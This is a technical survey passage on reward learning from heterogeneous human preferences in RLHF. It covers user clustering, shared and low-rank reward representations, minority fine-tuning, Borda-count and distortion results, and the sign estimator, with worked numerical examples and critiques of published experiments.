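### Clustering users

The minimax bound covers populations whose groups differ in unrelated ways. If many people share the same few preferences, a method that identifies which people have similar preferences can do better than the bound.

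Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups for *MaxMin-RLHF* with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with several reward functions, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each function to its assigned users, and repeats. Park and colleagues maximise a similar objective. They also give a version that trains policies directly with DPO and reassigns a few randomly chosen users in each round.

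The number of clusters, K, controls the tradeoff between estimation error and heterogeneity bias. With one cluster, the method pools everyone, and with one cluster per person, it fits a separate reward for each. Adding clusters raises estimation error because each reward is learned from fewer comparisons, but it lowers heterogeneity bias because the people within a cluster are more alike.

Park and colleagues' guarantee contains both effects. Apart from logarithms, the average log-likelihood that users lose by sharing a cluster's reward is at most a constant times

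√(kK/m) + average discrepancy

where m is the number of comparisons per person and k the number of features after the model has compressed them. The discrepancy compares a person's choices with those of the person's cluster. It is the largest difference, over all rewards in the class, between how well a reward predicts the person and how well it predicts the cluster. More data from the same people doesn't reduce it, so it plays the part of heterogeneity bias.

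The other term shrinks as the number of comparisons from each person, m, grows, but not as the cluster grows, which seems to defeat the purpose of grouping people. Park and colleagues explain that this is because the proof has to hold for every possible assignment of users to clusters. The resulting bound on lost reward falls only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons from each person. Their bounds for shared representations, covered below, fall faster, as 1/√m.

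m does matter to some extent, because assigning people to the correct group takes several answers from each person. In the 80/20 example, suppose a developer already knows that the groups have θ = +1 and θ = −1, and assigns each person to the group whose θ better fits their answers.

| Comparisons per person | People assigned wrongly | Majority members in the "minority" cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% |
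| 5 | 12% | 36% |
| 15 | 3% | 10% |

With five comparisons per person, more than a third of the people in the minority's cluster belong to the majority. These majority members happened to choose B at least three times, and the minority's reward will mispredict their later choices. The majority's cluster has a much smaller share of misassigned people because the majority is four times as large. Taking the group shares into account when assigning people would put fewer majority members but more minority members in the wrong cluster.

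### Shared representations

Clustering assumes that people fall into a few types. A weaker assumption is that they differ along a few dimensions, such as how much they value brevity, warmth or detail, and that each person combines these dimensions differently. For a linear reward this means

θ_i = B u_i

where B is a d × k matrix shared by everyone and u_i is a short list of k numbers for person i. The comparisons of all users help to estimate B, and each person's own comparisons have to determine only u_i. With d = 4,096 features, k = 10 dimensions and 1,000 people, fully separate rewards have 4.1 million parameters and the shared representation has about 51,000.

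Park and colleagues analyse this approach for general representations, including neural networks. Their bound on the reward that person i's policy loses has two parts. One falls with the total number of comparisons, Nm, and the other, of order √(k/m), falls only with the number from person i, m. They prove a matching lower bound of order √(k/m), so no amount of data from other people removes the second part. Someone who wasn't among the original labelers also benefits, because they need only enough comparisons to learn k numbers instead of d.

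The bound holds only if every person's true reward fits the shared representation exactly, an assumption that rules out heterogeneity bias. People's preferences must also be spread fairly evenly over all k dimensions. If only 1% of users care about some dimension, the pooled data contain little information about it, and the fitted B may omit it.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses a weakness of *MaxMin-RLHF*, which fits a separate reward to each group and then trains a policy for the group with the lowest reward. Fitting the rewards separately removes heterogeneity bias, but each group's error is of order √(d/n_g), which is large for a small minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead lets the groups share the representation B and claims that every group's error then falls as √(d/n), as if each group had supplied all the data.

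That claim can't hold for every group. A group that supplied no comparisons gives the fit no information about its u_g, yet the bound would guarantee it the same accuracy as the majority. The bound omits the error in u_g, which Park and colleagues include in theirs.

The shared form imposes no restriction when the number of shared dimensions, k, is at least the number of groups. With two groups and k = 2, for example, the columns of B can be the two groups' own parameters, so the best fit is the same as two separate fits. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments used two groups, with k = 2 for film reviews and k = 16 for mathematics.

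They nevertheless found large gains. In the film-review experiment the majority wanted concise text, while the minority's score gave 70% of its weight to positive sentiment and 30% to conciseness. In the other experiment, models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted elaborate, Socratic explanations, and both gave some weight to correct answers. The table lists the minority's average score:

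| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The mathematics results seem to show a break-even point, with sharing helping the minority when it supplies 10% of the data or less and separate rewards working better at 15% and 20%. But the scores for separate rewards are lower when the minority supplies 5% of the data than when it supplies 1%. The reported uncertainties are only a few thousandths, so they probably don't reflect how much the scores would change if the models were retrained, and the exact break-even point is unreliable.

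Since the shared layer doesn't restrict the rewards, the gains must come from how training finds those rewards. One plausible explanation is that the majority's comparisons shape the shared layer early and, when the minority has few comparisons, its reward stays close to that starting point. This would make the method a form of shrinkage.

### Low-rank rewards

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a large model by keeping its original weights fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The thin matrices have far fewer entries than the weight matrix, so there is much less to train. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each person a reward model of this kind. Person i's weights are the starting weights plus B W_i, where B is a d₁ × k matrix shared by everyone and W_i is a k × d₂ matrix specific to person i.

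Unlike Park and colleagues, they don't assume that this form is exactly right. With N people and m comparisons each, their bound on the reward lost by person i is a constant times the square root of four terms:

- an error in B, which falls with the total number of comparisons, Nm
- an error in W_i, of order kd₂/m
- a bias that depends on how much of the whole population's variation the k shared directions miss
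- a bias that depends on how much of person i's own weights they miss

The last two don't shrink with more data, and they are largest for unusual people. Suppose 90% of people differ from the starting weights by one unit in one direction, and 10% differ by one unit in a perpendicular direction. The best approximation with k = 1 keeps the majority's direction, so it fits the majority perfectly and discards everything that distinguishes the minority. With k = 2 the bias disappears for both groups, but estimation error increases because the second direction has to be estimated mainly from the minority's comparisons. The bound on the error in B increases accordingly.

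If both dimensions are 4,096 and k = 8, a separate LoRA model has 65,536 parameters per person. Sharing B among five people reduces this to about 39,300, or by 40%. For square matrices, the reduction cannot exceed half, however many people take part, because each person still needs their own W_i.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five workers with the most comparisons. Each worker supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. The best version of the method predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama-3 8B and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best earlier method. With 6,190 test comparisons, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. They tried three versions, and a different one did best with each model, so the reported gains of 1.4 and 0.8 points are probably somewhat too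 high.

The two best versions both began by training a single adaptation on data from all five workers. One used two of its three passes through the data for this pooled training, and the other used only 0.3 of a pass. Starting from the pooled fit therefore seems to help even when every worker has thousands of comparisons.

### Fine-tuning on minority data

A developer who has already trained a pooled reward can continue training it on one group's comparisons. If the loss is approximately quadratic, each step of gradient descent removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the group's own fit. After t steps with step size s, the fraction of the distance left along a direction with curvature h is

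(1 − sh)^t

Stopping early is thus another way to choose λ, and its advantage is that it treats each direction differently. With sh = 0.1, ten steps leave 35% of the distance, but they leave 90% along a direction with a tenth of the curvature. The reward moves faster where the group's comparisons are informative and stays near the pooled value elsewhere.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured what such fine-tuning does to both groups. They used two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP, arranged so that 15% of users had uncommon preferences. Their starting model was already personalised: it received a learned code for each user. The PAFO method adds examples of the user's past choices. The table shows how often each model predicted the users' choices correctly, in per cent:

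| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Personalised, trained on all users | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the minority | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| Minority comparisons given more weight | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
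| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy for the minority by 13 to 16 percentage points and lowered it for the majority by 15 to 29. The minority's comparisons evidently contained enough information to predict the group's preferences much better, so too little data wasn't the only reason for its low accuracy in the jointly trained model.

If the developer knows each user's group, the fine-tuned model can serve the minority and the original model can serve everyone else. The minority would then get 86.67% accuracy on Personal-LLM, and the majority wouldn't lose any accuracy. Because the minority is so small, the average over all users would be 88.9%, barely above PAFO's 88.65%, so that average is a poor guide to whether a separate reward is worth having.

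PAFO is meant for cases where group labels are available during training but not afterwards. Zhao and colleagues train a specialist model for each group, then train one final model to match the reward difference that the specialist for the user's group predicts on each comparison. The final model improved on the personalised starting model for both groups in both datasets, though the majority gained only 0.3 points on DSP. For the minority, it recovered 29% of the specialist's gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

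These results are consistent with the rule that a single θ can't match two different group optima, because the final model still receives information about the user and can give two people different rewards for the same response.

### Many sources and one ideal reward

In all these comparisons the standard for group g is θ_g. Shi and colleagues (2026) instead judge every source of feedback against one ideal reward. With M sources and K rounds of learning, their bound on the total regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, has the form

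√(K/M) + ω

up to constants and logarithms. Here ω limits how far the sources' choices depart from those that the ideal reward would produce. More sources reduce the first term and leave ω unchanged. With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, the bound is 150 for one source, 100 for four and 60 for a hundred. It can't fall below 50.

The form resembles the pooled error b² + vd/n, but the remedy is different. When the standard is θ_g, training a separate reward on the group's own comparisons can remove the bias once there are enough of them. When the standard is one ideal reward, a group that wants something else is treated as an imperfect source, and a reward that fits the group perfectly would reproduce its departures from the ideal. Separate rewards are therefore useful only if the developer treats the groups' differences as preferences to serve rather than errors to correct.

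## Aiming at the population average instead

A developer can't give each group its own reward without knowing who belongs to which group. On questions of fact or safety, the developer may also want everyone to get the same answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives both reasons for training a single policy, and argues that this policy should maximise the population-average reward. For linear rewards, the population-average reward has parameter θ_avg, the average of the group optima weighted by each group's share of the population. We assume here that the groups supply comparisons in the same proportions.

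The error relative to this target splits at the pooled optimum, as before:

θ̂ − θ_avg = (θ̂ − θ̄) + (θ̄ − θ_avg)

The estimation error is unchanged. The second term, which we call the aggregation bias, is one vector for the whole population rather than one per group. In the 80/20 example it is 0.569 − 0.600 = −0.031, so the standard fit is slightly below the population average.

Each group's heterogeneity bias contains this term and another:

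θ̄ − θ_g = (θ̄ − θ_avg) + (θ_avg − θ_g)

The minority's bias is −0.031 + 1.6 = 1.569. A method that recovers the population average exactly removes only the −0.031 term, so the minority's bias rises slightly, to 1.6.

The aggregation bias can also be large enough to reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, 70% of people have θ = +1 and 30% have θ = −5, so the average is −0.8, but the pooled optimum is +0.055.

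### Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard fit ranks responses by Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons of random pairs and can give every response its own reward.

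The proof uses the condition that the slope of the loss is zero at the optimum. When every response a has its own reward r(a), the condition holds for each response separately:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p̄(a ≻ b)

Both sums run over all responses, and the term with b = a is ½ on each side. The right-hand side is proportional to the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. A linear reward with few features satisfies only one such condition per feature, so its ranking can differ from the Borda ranking.

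Borda count and the average can disagree about which response is best. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

The medium summary ranks first by 0.013 under the pooled reward but last by 0.33 under the population average. Two groups slightly prefer the medium summary to the short one, while the third strongly prefers the short one. This strong preference again has less effect on choices than on an average.

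Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, there are two groups of equal size. One gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, however the developer samples the pairs. But if the third response's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, the top response in the standard fit changes from the second to the first. Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen on 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, inferring each political group's rewards from its answers. A different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136.

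The population average would be easier to estimate if people gave numbers instead of choosing between options. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a least-squares fit to people's utilities converges to the average utility. But real ratings are not utilities. In Raj's analysis of PRISM, people used the 0–100 scale differently, and a person who spreads ratings over a wider range would have more influence on the average.

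### Why anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the average reward from the same comparisons, or even rank the responses correctly by it. In the simplest of their three proofs, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by ten, and add people who are indifferent between all responses until the original people make up a tenth of the total. The average reward stays the same, but the choices are much closer to 50/50.

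Suppose the average preference for A over B is 0.6. If everyone has this preference, 64.6% choose A. If a tenth of the people have a preference of 6 and the rest are indifferent, 55.0% choose A. If a hundredth have a preference of 60 and the rest are indifferent, 50.5% do, and the share keeps approaching 50% as the group with a preference gets smaller and its preference gets stronger. If the average is −0.6, the share approaches 50% from below in the same way. For some populations, any fixed number of comparisons is therefore too few to show whether the average is positive or negative, and the developer can't tell from the average how many would be enough.

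Even unlimited comparisons of A and B can leave the sign of the population average unknown. The 70/30 population, whose average is negative, chooses A 51.4% of the time. A population in which everyone has θ = 0.055 chooses A at the same rate, although its average is positive.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average reward this can cost. They let each person's utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and assume that a person chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(κ(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The number κ sets how decisive people are. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which here stands for the KL penalty strength.) The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst population. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

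(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ))

however many people take part. This is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5.0 at κ = 10.

A simple construction gives the same factor. It has κ = 5 and a large number of responses, one of which is special. About 2.5% of people assign the special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 97.5% assign it 0 and the others 0.01. The first group almost always chooses the special response, the second chooses it slightly less than half the time, and overall every pair splits 50/50. The data therefore can't identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.025 and that of each other response is 0.0098. With many responses to choose from, any method will usually pick one of the others, whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

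The bound is close to 1 for small κ because σ is nearly a straight line when preferences are weak, and averaging a straight line loses nothing. This suggests a way around the problem for linear rewards. If two responses have almost the same features,

p̄ ≈ ½ + ¼ θ_avg·Δψ

so choices between very similar responses do reveal the average. In the 70/30 example, the standard fit gives +0.055 when Δψ = 1 but −0.77 when Δψ = 0.1, close to the true −0.8. The cost is precision, because people choose almost at random between similar responses, and at Δψ = 0.1 the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same standard error. How similar the responses must be also depends on the strongest preferences in the population, which the developer doesn't know.

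RLHF has higher distortion than the bound requires. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about κ, and with one it can grow exponentially in κ. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a policy that no other permitted policy beats in a majority of comparisons, has a distortion of about κ/2, the best possible for large κ. This method uses the win rates directly and doesn't estimate θ̂, so there is no error in θ̂ to split into estimation error and heterogeneity bias.

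### What extra information repairs

Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't lower the limit for either RLHF or Nash learning. The extra comparisons help only if the method uses the fact that they came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues propose three ways to use information about the annotators.

The cheapest needs two labels from each person. They approximate the pooled probability as

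p̄ ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

where m is the population-average difference in reward between two responses and V is the variance of that difference across people. The standard fit leaves out the second term. Pairs of labels from the same person make it possible to estimate V, much as repeated questions did earlier.

The correction is only approximate and can overshoot. In the 80/20 example, it moves the fitted value from 0.569 to about 0.68, further from the average of 0.600. It did better in Shirali and colleagues' simulation with three groups, where standard DPO favoured a compromise that ranked lower on average. The corrected version favoured the right responses, and a correction stronger than the theoretical one helped further.

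The second repair asks one person of every type about each pair and keeps only the unanimous answers. Suppose there are G equally common types. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all of them choose y₁ rather than all choosing y₂ are the product of their individual odds, so

log(P(all choose y₁)/P(all choose y₂)) = G × (average difference in reward)

Dividing the log-odds that all G types choose A rather than all choosing B by G gives the average θ exactly. The 80/20 population is equivalent to five equal-sized types, four with θ = +1 and one with θ = −1. All five choose A 7.7% of the time and B 0.38% of the time. The odds are therefore about 20 to 1 and the log-odds are 3, which divided by 5 gives the population average of 0.6.

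The other 92% of the panels are not used. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the average must ignore every panel whose members disagree.

Their third option is to fit a separate reward to each group and average the results. With 10,000 comparisons in the 80/20 example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Information needed | Aggregation bias | Standard error |
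|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | None | −0.031 | 0.021 |
| Unanimous panels of five | One person of each type per pair | 0 | 0.074 |
| Average of separate fits | Each person's group | 0 | 0.023 |

Averaging separate fits is the best use of group labels here. Unanimous panels have no bias, but their total error is larger than that of the standard fit.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward learned with this loss agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the standard fit. However, they redrew the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so no pairs were discarded. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of removing the bias but not the effect of losing data.

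### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a method for anonymous comparisons. Instead of using extra information, the method assumes that people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so for every person who differs from θ_avg in one direction, another differs by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Under this assumption, the majority's choice reveals which response has the higher average reward. Let t = θ_avg·Δψ be the average difference in reward and let e be one person's deviation from it, so that the pooled probability is

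p̄ = E[σ(t + e)]

If t = 0, the people with deviations e and −e choose y₁ with probabilities that add up to 1, so p̄ = ½. Raising t raises everyone's probability. Therefore p̄ is above ½ exactly when t is positive. (For nonlinear rewards, the difference between a person's deviations on the two responses has to be symmetric. The paper's stated assumption covers only each response separately, which isn't quite enough.)

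The size of p̄ still depends on how much people disagree, but its position relative to ½ does not. The sign estimator therefore replaces the log-loss with one that uses only the ranking:

L_sign(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (2cᵢ − 1) sign(θ·Δψᵢ)

The sign estimator chooses θ to minimise the share of comparisons that θ ranks wrongly minus the share it ranks correctly. With unlimited data, the resulting θ points in the direction of θ_avg, provided that the compared pairs include near-ties in every direction. In the earlier example with two equally common types, (2, −1) and (0, 1), the deviations are symmetric, so the sign estimator converges to the correct direction, while the standard fit stays 13 degrees away.

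The sign loss depends only on rankings, so it can't determine the length of θ. For a linear reward, the developer can compensate by adjusting the KL penalty strength β.

The loss is also hard to minimise because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a ranking changes. In practice, the method replaces sign(t) with the smooth function 2σ(λt) − 1 and increases λ from 1 to 15 during training. A convex approximation, such as the logistic loss, would be easier to minimise but would bring back the standard fit and its bias.

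Symmetry is a reasonable assumption if tastes vary around a common centre, as in the Gaussian models that economists often use, but it describes a majority and a minority poorly. If everyone within a group has the same θ, two groups are symmetric about the average only when they are the same size, so neither the 80/20 nor the 70/30 population is symmetric. In the 70/30 example, the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the standard fit because it also follows the 51.4% who choose A.

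### Slower estimation in exchange for less bias

*The Sign Estimator* proves that the angle between the estimate and θ_avg shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

The slower rate comes from the jumps in the loss. Rotating θ away from θ_avg by a small angle α changes the ranking of a fraction of pairs proportional to α. These pairs are near-ties, where the majority exceeds 50% only by an amount proportional to α, so the expected loss rises by about α². The random variation in this change comes only from the same pairs and is about √(α/n). A rotation is reliably detectable only when the expected rise exceeds the random variation, which happens when α is about n^(−1/3). With a smooth loss, the random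 variation is smaller, about α/√n, and the same comparison gives n^(−1/2).

For the two types (2, −1) and (0, 1), with Gaussian feature differences, large-sample formulas give these typical angular errors:

| Comparisons | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23° | 29° |
| 1,000 | 14.5° | 13.5° |
| 10,000 | 13.3° | 6.3° |
| 100,000 | 13.2° | 2.9° |

The standard fit is more accurate with 100 comparisons because it has less sampling noise. As comparisons are added, its error levels off at the aggregation bias of about 13°, while the sign estimator keeps improving and overtakes it. This happens at a small sample size because there are only two features. More features would increase the sampling error of both methods, and the sign estimator would need more comparisons to overtake the standard fit.

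### The experiment with simulated personas

*The Sign Estimator* tests the method on 200 simulated personas. GPT-4o-mini played each persona as a "digital twin" of a real person, using a summary of that person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For each persona and each of 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, the model's output gave the exact probability of choosing the first answer. The experimenters fitted a linear reward with 2,880 features to each persona's probabilities, treated these 200 rewards as the truth, and simulated comparisons from them. They therefore knew θ_avg, but nothing ensured that the deviations from it were symmetric.

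The standard fit was 63° away from θ_avg, and the sign estimator was 41° away. The sign estimator also disagreed with the true average on fewer pairs, 8.2% instead of 11.6%. This is a 29% reduction, although the text describes it as about 40%. The disagreement rate is easier to interpret than the angle. If the features varied equally in all directions, an angle of 63° would reverse about 35% of the pairs rather than 11.6%, so much of the angular error must lie in directions that rarely matter for these answers.

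The size of the training sample is unclear. The text reports the angles for n = 200,000 but describes 4,000 simulated users with five pairs each, which makes 20,000 comparisons. With 2,880 features, the larger sample has about 69 comparisons per feature and the smaller has about seven. By the earlier lower bound of 2√(d/n), the standard fit's sampling error in a typical reward difference would be at least 0.24 with the larger sample and 0.76 with the smaller.

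Does the 63° mostly reflect aggregation bias, then, or estimation error? A second experiment, which multiplied the variance of the personas' deviations from the average, gives some evidence:

| Variance between personas | Standard fit, angle | Sign estimator, angle | Standard fit, disagreement | Sign estimator, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
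| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

If people did not differ, there would be no aggregation bias. The standard fit's angle falls by only about one degree for each unit of variance removed, and a straight line through the four values still gives 62° at zero variance. This rough extrapolation suggests that most of the 63° comes from the finite sample or incomplete training. The sign estimator's lead of more than 20° would then also have little to do with removing bias. It may instead come from the optimisation, since the standard fit used a learning rate of 0.0001 and the sign estimator used 0.01. Fitting both methods to 200 copies of the same persona would directly test whether the error and the lead persist without aggregation bias.

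The experiment also tested the EM algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues use to cluster people, averaging the clusters' rewards at the end. Two clusters gave a better estimate of θ_avg than the standard fit, but the estimate got worse with three and five, and the sign estimator was more accurate than all of them. *The Sign Estimator* suggests that splitting the sample increased the variance, or that the algorithm got stuck in poor solutions. The first explanation is plausible if n was 20,000. Five equal clusters would then have had 4,000 comparisons each for 2,880 features, and five answers per person are few for assigning people to clusters.

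### Whether the average is the right target

*The Sign Estimator* defends the average with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

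Comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a rule combines the groups' rewards for each response into one number, and its ranking of responses doesn't depend on these constants, the rule must be a weighted sum. Weighting each person equally then gives the population average.

This excludes maximising the reward of the worst-off group. In the example with summaries, that rule chooses the medium summary, which gives every group a reward of 1. If 10 is added to the third group's rewards, the rule instead chooses a random mix of short and long summaries, which gives the other two groups 2 each, even though nobody's choices have changed. But the result covers only rules that evaluate one response at a time. A developer could still maximise the smallest gain any group makes over the starting model, because a constant added to a group's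 rewards cancels when the gain is calculated.

Aiming at the average can protect a minority that the standard fit overrides. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer a response (reward 1, against 0.5 for the alternative) that the other 10% find offensive (−10 against 0.5). The standard fit favours the offensive response because people choose it 56% of the time, but its average reward is −0.1, against 0.5 for the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly describe a college-admissions assistant that learns to say little about grants for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes. That example counts against the standard fit more than against the average, since information about grants matters far more to the students who need it than leaving it out matters to everyone else.

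When a minority and the majority disagree with equal strength, the average always favors the majority. The minority's preference prevails only if its reward difference is more than (1 − w_g)/w_g times the majority's, where w_g is the minority's share of the population. That is four times for a group with 20% of the population and 99 times for a group with 1%.

These ratios also require rewards to be comparable between people. In a Bradley-Terry model, a large reward difference means someone chooses consistently, which can reflect strong feelings or careful reading. Two people who care equally about an answer get different weights in θ_avg if one of them is more easily distracted. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't address this, because it takes the utilities as given.

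Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement, which a policy could meet while still serving some people badly. In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1 and a uniform starting model, a policy trained on the exact average chooses A 99.8% of the time. The majority loses 0.001 relative to its own optimum and the minority loses 0.996, for an average loss of 0.20. Giving each minority member four times the weight would give A and B the same weighted average reward, so training would leave the starting model unchanged. Each group would then lose 0.431, which would more than double the average loss but cut the minority's loss by more than half. Shirali and colleagues use the average, but they regard the choice of weights as a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.
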